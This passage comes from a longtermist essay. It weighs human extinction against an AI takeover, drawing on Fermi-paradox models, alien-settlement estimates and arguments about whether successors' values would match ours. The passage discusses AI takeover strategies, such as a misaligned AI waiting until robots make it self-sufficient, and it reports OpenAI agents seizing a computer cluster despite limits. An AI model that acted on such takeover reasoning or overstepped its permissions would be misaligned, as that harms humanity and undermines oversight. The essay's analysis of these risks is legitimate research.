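MacAskill thinks an AI that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. The main argument for this view is that an AI can pursue most goals only while it keeps running. Cotra points out that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us". An AI clever enough to defeat humanity should see this and wait until it could survive without people.

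In several accounts, AI builds up its strength before taking over. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers AIs that are no cleverer than people but quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Rodriguez in an interview that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI will gain enormous economic and military advantages. At first, unskilled workers might do much of the building by following an AI's instructions on their phones. Kokotajlo expects takeover and human extinction to follow by default, because AI could pursue its goals better without people.

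Humans might also lose power gradually. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts this with a sudden attack by a rogue AI and thinks either could end in extinction. If people handed machines one job after another, the machines would already be running the economy by the time humans disappeared.

An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months, though, might prefer a small chance of success now to no chance later. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that if there were many separate rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to gain from mass deaths. He also considers impatient AIs, which care much less about the distant future. They would have less reason to take over at all, and might be more willing to make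 deals with humans.

An AI that survived the early years would be hard to destroy. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Once AI had settled several star systems, no accident on Earth could end its civilisation.

For an AI that can plan and carry out a takeover, an 80 to 95 per cent chance of founding a lasting civilisation seems more reasonable than the 50 per cent in Riché's examples. The 50 per cent figure may be a better estimate for a reckless attack in the next few years.

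### Robots and factories in late 2026

How long an AI would have to wait before it could survive without people depends largely on robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. China took 59 per cent of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Many industrial robots repeat one task in one place, and people still bring them parts and repair them.

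Humanoid robots could in principle take over those remaining jobs, but far fewer of these robots exist. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that makers shipped about 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

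The humanoid robots now in commercial use do narrow tasks. At a warehouse in Georgia, a humanoid called Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates. Robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina loaded over 90,000 metal parts in 11 months. Tesla started a production line for its Optimus robot in the last quarter of 2026 and says it will need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

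In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about what follows from these trends. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had written about small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still have not. Robot hands are much less sensitive than human hands, and a robot that needs repair every week is of little use. Chip-making also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest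 of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra answers that a chip shortage gives companies a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. AI might also bypass robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running. If makers ship 40,000 humanoids in 2026 and double shipments every year, they will have shipped about 20 million by the end of 2034. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 a year by 2030 implies slightly faster growth. So Cotra's ten years is possible on numbers alone. But current humanoids could not do most of the work, and many of those shipped would wear out before 2034, so Lee's doubts about quality and repair are the stronger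 reason to expect a longer wait.

An AI would not have to build the robots itself. RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

AI could also take over while it still needed people. Cotra thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while humans did essential physical work for them. The AI systems would then have a strong reason to keep many humans alive. If the AI later broke down, those people could try to recover, so evidence about new species would matter little.

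An AI that no longer needed people might still spare them. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and would kill about half of all people on average. Most of the extinction risk comes from AI industry making Earth unliveable. But Greenblatt thinks that protecting humans would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of its eventual resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough for it to protect them.

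One reader of Greenblatt's post put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction, partly because humans would fight back. These disagreements matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time, but they hardly affect the chance of a successor species, because the AI would control Earth however many people it killed.

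### When people misuse AI

People might also use AI to destroy one another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes how AI could cause or worsen a war. It could speed up weapons development and lead rival powers to believe that the winner will control everything. Automated systems could misjudge a threat or weaken nuclear deterrence. A terrorist could also use AI to design a pathogen. The AI in these examples isn't trying to replace humanity, and if everyone died it would soon lose electricity.

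In a *Discussion Thread* on an effective altruism forum, a participant named Owen argued that most existential risk from AI would not end all intelligence from Earth, and that a future war was more likely to do so. Another participant estimated the chance of losing all such intelligence this century, from any cause, at around 1 per cent, partly because engineers could make artificial life extremely hardy, with hardware as compact as a seed. A critic replied that technology able to destroy all intelligence might arrive before anyone knew how to protect against it.

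Misuse that killed everyone would also end AI only if AI still depended on people. Cotra imagines a plague that kills everyone in early 2036, and thinks AI could probably carry on for centuries. Those AI systems would be left with the planet without having attacked anyone, and their goals might be much closer to human ones than a hostile AI's. They might also do nothing once nobody was left to give them instructions.

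Evolutionary evidence may therefore matter for only a limited time. Suppose the annual risk of a pandemic that kills everyone stays constant for the next 50 years. If AI becomes self-sufficient in ten years, only about a fifth of that risk falls in the period when extinction would leave no working AI behind. If it takes 50 years, all of the risk falls in that period.

### How much AI risk the evidence touches

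Let e be the share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction without a successor AI, and b the share that end in collapse. The rest are takeovers. The fallback value F counts fully after extinction, but only with probability 1 − c after a collapse. If evidence about evolution raises F, the average loss from an AI catastrophe falls by the rise in F multiplied by

e + b(1 − c).

The table uses invented figures to show how much this share can vary. It assumes that AI acting on its own goals causes 80 per cent of the catastrophes and misuse causes the other 20. A tenth of the misuse cases kill everyone, the rest cause a collapse, and c is 0.85.

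| What happens when AI acts on its own goals | Takeover | Extinction without a successor AI | Collapse | Share the evidence touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts in 90% of cases, and a tenth of its failures kill everyone | 72% | 3% | 25% | 7% |
| It lasts in 50% of cases, and a tenth of its failures kill everyone | 40% | 6% | 54% | 14% |
| It lasts in 50% of cases, and all its failures kill everyone | 40% | 42% | 18% | 45% |

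If the evidence raised F from 0.07 to 0.75, the average loss would fall by only about 0.04 under the top row's assumptions, but by 0.30 under the bottom row's. The bottom row requires AI that often fails to keep itself running yet always kills every human first. RAND's study makes that combination hard to believe. The middle row may suit the next few years, while AI still depends on human workers. The top row may suit a time when AI can choose to wait until it no longer needs them.

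## Would civilisations from elsewhere fill the gap?

Even if no other species on Earth builds a civilisation, aliens might settle the space that humanity leaves empty. Estimates of a, the share of that space they would settle, range from almost zero to about 90 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about how to reason from our own existence, not about astronomy.

If aliens are common, they will hold some of the space within humanity's reach whether or not humanity survives. That space does not affect the comparison between catastrophes, so *a* should cover only the space that a civilisation from Earth would settle if it could.

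### How convergence affects aliens

Evidence that intelligence evolves easily raises both r and a. Suppose a thousand planets within reach have complex animals. We should expect one civilisation among them if one planet in a thousand produces a technological species, and 500 if half do.

But nobody knows how many planets have animals, or even life. If the early steps were extremely hard, aliens are rare however easy the last step is. Mills and colleagues' argument that the early steps were not hard therefore matters much more for a than for r.

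### The Fermi question and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a civilisation could spread through it in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, so a single early civilisation could have settled it many times over, yet astronomers have found no sign of one.

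The *Great Filter* is whatever prevents nearly all dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. It could lie behind us, for example if life almost never begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations almost always destroy themselves. Either kind makes aliens rarer, but only a filter ahead of us is bad news for humanity.

### Why an empty sky may not be surprising

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle comes from treating rough guesses as if they were certain. Suppose a star must meet nine conditions to have a civilisation, and our best guess for the chance of meeting each is 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

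Now suppose we know only that each probability lies between 0 and 20 per cent. The best guess for each is still 10 per cent, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is now 21 per cent, because several of the probabilities may be far below 10 per cent.

Sandberg and colleagues applied this to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They used these ranges:

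| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets around each of those stars | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of those planets where life begins | Almost 0 to almost 1 |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

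The fourth factor is by far the most uncertain. Their middle estimate is that life begins about once per habitable planet, but the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the first chemical steps were.

The average result is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low ends use only failed searches of nearby stars, while the high ends assume that a civilisation could have settled our part of the galaxy by now.

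The empty sky also suggests where the filter lies. It greatly lowers the estimated chance that life begins, but lowers the estimated median lifetime of a civilisation by no more than about half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably in our past. That conclusion would change if we knew the factors in our past to within seven orders of magnitude.

Their calculation also shows that the evidence from crows and apes can change a only slightly. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic published value, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell only from 38 to 32 per cent. So r and a are probably less closely linked than in the earlier example, where both were either 0.9 or 0.1.

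These figures cover only civilisations that exist now. Aliens that appear in the next several billion years could also settle the space we leave empty, so *a* could be well above zero even if we are alone today.

### Why fast-expanding aliens might explain our early arrival

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reaches a very different conclusion. It starts from the hard-steps model, in which the chance that a civilisation appears grows as the time available raised to the power of the number of hard steps. Small stars can last up to two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets stay habitable for even a fraction of that time, nearly all civilisations should appear on them in the distant future. With six hard steps, humans would be among the first 11 per cent of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable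 for more than 10 billion years, and among the first 1 per cent if some stayed habitable for over a trillion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that new civilisations can arise only until "grabby" ones fill the universe. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, last indefinitely, visibly change the space they control and stop new civilisations from arising there. Any civilisation that sees no sign of them must therefore have arisen early.

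The model has three inputs:

- **The power n.** Dates from Earth's history suggest a value of about 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** Hanson and colleagues estimate this by treating our own date as typical of when such civilisations begin.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expansion would leave huge altered regions visible in our sky. If aliens travel at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming. The empty sky counts strongly against speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

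With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Together they eventually fill all of space, so *a* is close to 1. If our descendants expanded too, they would meet one of these civilisations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If no one expanded from Earth, the aliens would take about twice as long to reach it, so a successor species would often have time to evolve first.

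Tristan Cook rebuilt and extended this model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) and got a different answer. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for a similar time, but they judge how early we are against civilisations on all planets. If we use only the similar planets for both, humans are not especially early. If we use all planets for both, our early date suggests that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are rarely habitable, and in either case no deadline is needed.

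Cook's central assumptions gave an 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The inconsistency is a serious problem for the argument from earliness, but Cook's answer depends on small stars being poorly suited to life. If astronomers learned that planets around small stars can support advanced life, the Center on Long-Term Risk's model would favour grabby aliens too.

### When our existence counts as evidence

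Neither of those results uses the self-indication assumption, under which our existence favours theories that predict more observers like us. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) applies this assumption and narrows the rate of civilisations to a range of about three orders of magnitude, however uncertain we were at the start. The assumption favours a high rate, but if the rate were too high, somebody would have taken over our galaxy before we evolved.

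If civilisations expand at speed v and light travels at speed c, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is

1 − v³/c³.

This is 88 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine-tenths of it. Olson also gives a formula for how much of the universe life will eventually fill. At half the speed of light it gives about 95 per cent, even if astronomers searched the whole sky and found nobody. Olson calls the self-indication assumption the weakest part of the argument.

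Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) comes closer to estimating a. Finnveden simulated civilisations spreading at 80 per cent of the speed of light and gave more weight to worlds with more copies of us. On average, a civilisation from Earth would be the first to reach only 5 per cent of the space within its range. If it never set out, aliens would eventually settle 64 per cent of that space, which the post's summary rounds to 70. Other assumptions gave between 50 and 80 per cent. These figures are lower than Olson's partly because Finnveden's average gives more weight to worlds where humanity would get more space, and those worlds tend to have fewer aliens.

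### Where the 84 per cent comes from

In a 2025 calculation, Riché estimated that other civilisations would claim 84 per cent or more of the resources humanity would have used. It builds on Cook's model, which considers many possible worlds that differ in how hard life is, which planets are habitable and how fast civilisations expand. The model rules out worlds that conflict with our empty sky and gives each of the others a weight:

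probability of the world × number of copies of us whose civilisations expand × space each of them would settle.

Riché measured areas on one of Cook's graphs and found that, on a weighted average across worlds, about 16 per cent of humanity's space would stay empty for ever if humanity never settled it. That leaves 84 per cent for other civilisations, or 64 per cent when the same method is used with Finnveden's more cautious assumptions about how often life begins.

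The second term in the weight needs the most explanation. The universe may be so large that exact copies of Earth exist far beyond what we could ever see. A copy of you that faces the same decision for the same reasons will choose as you do. Under *causal decision theory*, you consider only what your own action causes. Under *evidential decision theory*, you choose the action you would be most glad to learn you had taken. If you follow the evidential theory and decide to work on preventing pandemics, you learn that your copies do so too, and you count what all of them achieve.

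Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In the quiet world, no aliens are within reach and humanity would settle ten galaxies. In the busy world, humanity would settle only five, and the share of that space that aliens would otherwise take, a, is 0.9 rather than zero. The busy world also has a thousand times as many copies of Earth. Someone who counts only the effects of their own choice gives the quiet world a weight of 10 and the busy world a weight of 5, so a averages 0.3. Someone who also counts the effects of the copies' choices gives the busy world a weight of 5,000, so a averages about 0.9. Both think the two worlds are equally likely, but the second person gives the busy world more weight because the copies' choices together achieve much more there.

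Accepting the self-indication assumption has much the same effect, because it makes the busy world a thousand times as likely. Someone who counts only causal effects can therefore still get a high value of a. The low values apply to people who reject both the assumption and the evidential way of choosing. The table gives Riché's estimates of a.

| How copies of Earth count | Finnveden's cautious assumptions | Cook's central assumptions |
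|---|---|---|
| Not at all | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| By their number | Probably slightly above 64% | 90% |
| By their number and the space each would settle | 64% | 84% |

Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should mostly follow evidential decision theory, since it implies that far more is at stake. This argument is weak because it assumes that we can compare the stakes under two theories on a common scale, and because it would have us follow a theory that we think is almost certainly wrong, as long as that theory implied enough copies.

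The high figures also depend on caring about total wellbeing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, someone who counts copies but cares about average wellbeing should act as though we are probably alone. Each civilisation also controls less when there are many of them. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* rates an early filter as very plausible in itself and says our choices would matter a great deal if there was one, although the more plausible ways of reasoning from our existence count against it.

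### Taking resources from aliens

If humanity went extinct and left no AI behind, aliens could settle the space that humans would otherwise have settled. An AI that expanded from Earth would get there first. A surviving human civilisation would also keep aliens out, but it would use the resources well, whereas a misaligned AI might waste them.

Suppose r is 0.35, a is 0.6, and successors and aliens are both as good as humans. F is then 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.74, so the loss from extinction is 0.26. If an AI instead fills the same space with worthless structures, the loss is 1. If an AI takes over Earth but never leaves it, it prevents a successor from evolving but does not stop the aliens, so t is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. In this example, expansion accounts for more than half of the harm from the expanding AI.

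For this reason, Riché suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to colonise space. Developers could remove this preference later if they were confident that the AI was safe. The plan would help only if the preference survived when other parts of the training had failed. And if aliens would do more harm than good, it would be better to keep them out.

The AI might also fight the aliens. Finnveden's simulation suggests that a civilisation from Earth would find others already controlling 95 per cent of the space it could reach, so a war could destroy far more than humanity's own share. In that case t could be well below zero.

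### If civilisations rarely last

Another explanation for the empty sky is that intelligence is common but few civilisations last long enough to expand. Strong evidence for convergence makes this more plausible, because it removes one reason aliens might be rare. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that civilisations may be unable to keep growing exponentially, in which case ours may not expand either.

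The self-indication assumption supports this pessimism. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that 50 per cent or 1 per cent of civilisations like ours go on to expand. If the figure is 1 per cent, there can be fifty times as many civilisations like ours without any visible change to our sky, so under the assumption we should be 98 per cent confident in the lower figure. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits this argument to Katja Grace, who called it "SIA doomsday".

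If a successor would face equally severe dangers, the loss from extinction stays the same on a scale where the human future is 1. But the human future would itself be worth much less, so preventing extinction would matter less compared with, for example, curing diseases today. The pessimistic argument has little effect on decisions for people who care about total value. It makes the 1 per cent case fifty times as likely, but each civilisation's expected future in that case is only a fiftieth as large, so the two cases matter equally.

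An AI that had taken over and was ready to expand would have escaped most of these dangers. Leaving aliens aside, if humanity had only a one in ten chance of lasting, an AI-run future a tenth as good as a lasting human one would have a t of 1.

AI takeovers are a poor explanation for the empty sky, because an AI that destroyed its makers could expand just as they would have. Takeovers would explain it only if the AI stayed at home or was hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it could be hard to see, because machines might spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, and searches for that would miss them. If machines are already spreading unseen, a is higher than the empty sky suggests.

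### A range for a

About 0.05 to 0.5 seems reasonable for people who give copies of Earth no extra weight, and about 0.6 to 0.9 for people who do. In the first range, the low end reflects how rarely life may begin, and the high end reflects some credence in grabby aliens. Aliens would arrive late, after some stars had burned out, and Riché's rough allowance for this lowers 84 per cent to 79 per cent. MacAskill's figure of around 50 per cent falls between the two ranges, so it works as a compromise but fits neither way of reasoning well.

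Suppose again that r is 0.35 and that everyone's future is equally good. If a is 0.2, F is 0.48 and extinction loses 0.52. If a is 0.8, F is 0.87 and extinction loses only 0.13. Raising r to 0.43, as good evidence of convergence did in the earlier example, would add about 0.06 to F in the first case and less than 0.02 in the second.

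## Would a successor's future be as good as a human one?

Most of the estimates so far have treated successors and aliens as equal to humans, and an AI that takes over as worthless. With r at 0.35 and a at 0.2, F is 0.48 if successors and aliens are as good as humans, and 0.24 if they are half as good. Nobody has observed another civilisation, so any estimate of s, x or t depends on reasoning about where values come from and how long they last.

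### Would evolution produce similar values elsewhere?

Riché guesses that alien civilisations would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value as humanity from the same resources. Riché is very uncertain, giving a 50 per cent chance that the true figure is between 90 and 105 per cent and an 80 per cent chance that it is between 25 and 200 per cent.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) introduces two arguments for it. One is that selection allows little variety. Before a civilisation can spread through space, its species has to dominate a planet, and some of its societies have to outgrow the others in population, trade and science. Companies and governments then compete to build advanced AI, and the long-run future may depend on the ten to ten thousand people with the most influence over it. If similar individuals tend to win these contests everywhere,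 civilisations will differ less than their biology suggests. The winners may be ambitious rather than kind, but that applies to humans too, and s and x measure only how others compare with us.

Cooperation may also evolve for the same reasons on any planet. The biologist Martin Nowak described five ways natural selection can favour helping others and gave a simple condition for each.

| Route | Why helping pays | Helping can spread if |
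|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives carry the same genes | Relatedness > cost ÷ benefit |
| Direct reciprocity | The other individual may return the favour | Chance of meeting again > cost ÷ benefit |
| Indirect reciprocity | Helpers gain a good reputation | Chance of knowing another's reputation > cost ÷ benefit |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers live near other helpers | Benefit ÷ cost > number of neighbours |
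| Group selection | Groups of helpers outgrow other groups | Benefit ÷ cost > 1 + (largest group size ÷ number of groups) |

For example, if a favour takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 4, direct reciprocity can work when the chance of the two meeting again is above 25 per cent. These conditions are not specific to humans or to Earth.

Evolutionary mechanisms explain cooperation better than they explain compassion for outsiders. Kin selection, direct reciprocity and network reciprocity work best in families and small groups, so a large society has to rely more on reputation or on competition between groups. Such competition can reward people for being loyal to their own group and cruel to others. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, suggests that a new species might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty only to members of the same group.

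Tomasik thinks that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a less compassionate one. He suspects that a random species would do worse than humans, because humans value compassion unusually highly. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted by Riché, gives reasons to doubt that humans are so special, including genocide, the growth of factory farming and a degree of planned aggression unique among primates.

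The difficulty of evolving technology may make a successor more like us. Cumulative culture seems to have developed alongside cooperation among strangers. If a species needs both to build a civilisation, the few that succeed will be unusually sociable, so the requirement that lowers r would also raise s. A successor on Earth would probably also inherit a vertebrate's capacity for pain and perhaps a mammal's attachment to its young. Aliens would have to evolve their own versions of these traits, which is a reason to put x slightly below s.

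The other argument for similarity is that nobody can predict the value of a future lasting billions of years from the character of the people who start it. Suppose the most influential people when the future is decided have an 80 per cent chance of being compassionate if they are human, but only 50 per cent if they are aliens. If compassionate founders produce a good future 55 per cent of the time and others 45 per cent of the time, the chance of a good future is 53 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for aliens. That makes x about 0.94, despite the large difference in compassion. If the founders' values matter more, and those rates are 90 and 10 per cent, x falls to 0.68.

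The first pair of figures suits a future in which values drift. The second pair is more realistic if AI preserves its founders' goals almost indefinitely, as MacAskill argues it could. So the reasons to think a takeover would last are also reasons to doubt that all civilisations are about equally good. Riché acknowledges that the detailed case for similarity leaves out the arguments against it, so 95 to 99 per cent looks too high for a central estimate.

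### Could a small difference in values ruin the future?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, makes the best-known argument against similarity in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Each of his examples removes one part of human values. A mind that never got bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what caused them might feel that it had helped a friend who didn't exist. A mind that valued discovery but not experience might learn everything about the universe with nobody there to enjoy it.

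Yudkowsky argues that boredom would not necessarily evolve everywhere, even though trying new things is useful, because an efficient agent explores only as much as it needs to and then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way evolution built them. He would welcome a future full of strange beings who enjoyed lives very unlike ours, but he thinks it would almost certainly not come about unless human values guided events towards it. Wanting the universe to be full of varied, happy minds is a human value, and an AI that maximises paperclips would not share it.

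On this argument, value is more like a product than a sum. If a good future has ten equally important ingredients, losing one removes a tenth of the value when they add up, but all of it when they multiply. When they multiply, even getting each ingredient 90 per cent right leaves only 35 per cent of the value.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a more formal version called "extremal Goodhart". Two sets of values may agree about ordinary situations because both developed in response to them. A very powerful agent would search a far larger range of possible futures, and the one it liked best might be no better than a random one by anyone else's standards.

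How much we lose depends on how an AI's ratings of possible futures differ from ours. Suppose the two sets of ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. If the AI chooses its favourite future, we get on average 90 per cent of the improvement over a random future that we would get by choosing our own, whether the AI searches a hundred futures or a trillion. We would lose nearly everything only if the correlation vanished at the extremes, and Carlsmith notes that anyone making the argument needs to explain when and why this happens.

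Carlsmith also worries that the argument proves too much. Some of his friends would be content with perfect experiences in a simulation, which Yudkowsky thinks would leave the future without value. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering agree about most everyday choices, but the first group wants a universe full of bliss and the second would prefer an empty one. If small differences in values were enough to ruin the future, most humans would ruin it by one another's standards, and a person could not trust the values they will hold in ten years. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many humans would do far better with the future than an AI that wanted only paperclips.

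Fragility among humans would affect s less than it might seem, because the human future worth 1 is an average over everyone who might shape it. If your own values have a 10 per cent chance of guiding a human future and an 8 per cent chance of guiding a successor's, and every other future is worthless to you, s is still 0.8. s is low only if values differ much more between species than they do within ours.

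If Yudkowsky is right about every non-human mind, then s, x and t are all close to zero, which makes F close to zero however likely a successor is. Extinction and takeover would then be about equally bad, and evidence about evolution would hardly matter. One is much worse than the other only on a more moderate view, in which worthwhile values often evolve in other species but AI training often fails to produce them.

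### Is AI closer to us than another species?

AI has one clear advantage over a successor species, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the descendants of raccoons would know about us only from what they dug up. Developers also train AI systems to be helpful and honest. If that training went slightly wrong, an AI might end up with a distorted idea of helpfulness, which is much closer to human values than the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

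But an AI could know what people value without sharing those values. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view that reality corrects an AI's mistaken beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but not its goals. Nate Soares of MIRI expects the first advanced AIs to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", whose final goals will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith points out that human minds are rather like this too.

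AI also lacks the history that gave social animals their feelings. Animals feel pain because it kept their ancestors away from harm, and many care for relatives because those relatives carried the same genes. Training rewards an AI for behaviour that its developers rate highly, which might produce real concern for people or only a desire for good ratings. Nowak's routes to cooperation don't show that an AI would care about others either. Copies of one AI could cooperate perfectly with each other and still have no reason to help anyone else, and an AI that had taken over the world would not need favours or a good reputation.

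The OpenAI agents that took over a computer cluster did not treat humans as obstacles, which is some evidence against built-in hostility to people. But the takeover is also evidence that they would ignore limits to get what they wanted. We can infer little from this about how such systems would use a galaxy's resources.

A takeover would be evidence that the AI has bad values, a point Riché quotes from Lukas Finnveden. Developers train AI not to disempower people, so if an AI does it anyway, the training must have partly failed. An AI willing to lie, steal and kill is also more likely to succeed in taking over. Suppose 70 per cent of advanced AIs have decent values, and that these have a 1 per cent chance of taking over while the others have a 10 per cent chance. Then only 19 per cent of the AIs that take over would have decent values. We therefore can't estimate t from how the average chatbot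 behaves.

### When could an AI-run future be good?

In 2018, Christiano described two ways an AI-run universe could be valuable. The AI might want what humans want, or its flourishing might be worth something even though its goals differed from ours. He guessed that the second possibility would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by building an unaligned AI, but said that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

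People who are optimistic about AI often compare it to a child who grows up with different tastes from its parents. Christiano thought it equally realistic to compare it to a company such as PepsiCo, spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also warned against confusing an AI that deserves kindness with an AI that would use power well. A conscious AI could suffer if people mistreated it and still fill the galaxy with things of no value. Companies might train an AI to seem sympathetic, which would make the two easier to confuse.

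He nevertheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather hand them the universe than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If nothing of value follows extinction, an AI passes this test when its future is at least 90 per cent as good as an aligned AI's. The possibility of a successor species raises that threshold. If what follows extinction is half as good as an aligned AI's future, for example, the threshold is 95 per cent.

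Christiano's most promising candidate was a civilisation that had evolved inside a computer simulation much as humans evolved on Earth. He was more confident about it because it would come from the same range of possible civilisations as ours. His reasoning supports a high value for s, but it gives little reason to expect a good future from AI systems trained in the usual way.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that many people place a low value on unaligned AIs because they picture an AI that makes paperclips. A more realistic AI might be conscious and have many interests. If unaligned AIs were 70 per cent likely to be conscious, that uncertainty alone would reduce the expected value of their lives by only 30 per cent. They might also have richer experiences than humans, or care more about total wellbeing, since few humans make it their main goal.

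These are good reasons not to set t at exactly zero. But the 70 per cent calculation assumes that conscious AIs would create as much wellbeing as humans would. Christiano doubted that an AI with other goals would produce much valuable experience by accident. The AI's goals probably matter more in the long run than whether the original AI was conscious.

In 2022, Soares compared futures shaped by humans, aliens and misaligned AI on a scale from strong utopia to strong dystopia. Two outcomes near the middle differed in whether they contained conscious beings. One reader objected that the comparison made the human future good by definition, because it assumed that people had solved every problem in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. That assumption is too favourable to humanity for estimating t, because people may avoid a takeover and then use AI for selfish or foolish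 purposes.

### The successor's own AI

A successor species would eventually have to deal with AI as well. r already accounts for the possibility that its AI destroys it and then breaks down, leaving no lasting civilisation. If its AI instead took over and lasted, the loss should be counted in s.

Suppose that humanity, if it avoids the present catastrophe, has a 20 per cent chance of losing control to AI later, and that a successor species would have a 40 per cent chance. If the two are otherwise alike and AI-run futures are worthless, then s, the value of a successor's future relative to a human one, is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If an AI-run future is 40 per cent as good as one in which the species keeps control, s rises to 0.86, because less is lost when AI takes over. Someone who is more optimistic about AI-run futures should therefore also be more optimistic about successors.

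There is no strong reason to expect a successor to manage this transition better or worse than humans. It might be more cautious, especially if it learned what happened to us, but it would face the same competition for power and so be tempted to hurry. Riché observes that people who think humans are especially bad at controlling AI should rate aliens more highly, possibly above humanity.

A reader asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose was much like letting another civilisation take over. Riché answered that it is better to treat humans and aliens as random samples from all civilisations that could spread through space, since aliens also have a chance of aligning their AI. A misaligned AI, however, comes from a civilisation that has already failed to align its AI. Even someone who cannot tell humans and aliens apart therefore has a reason to put t below x.

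### How the answer depends on what matters

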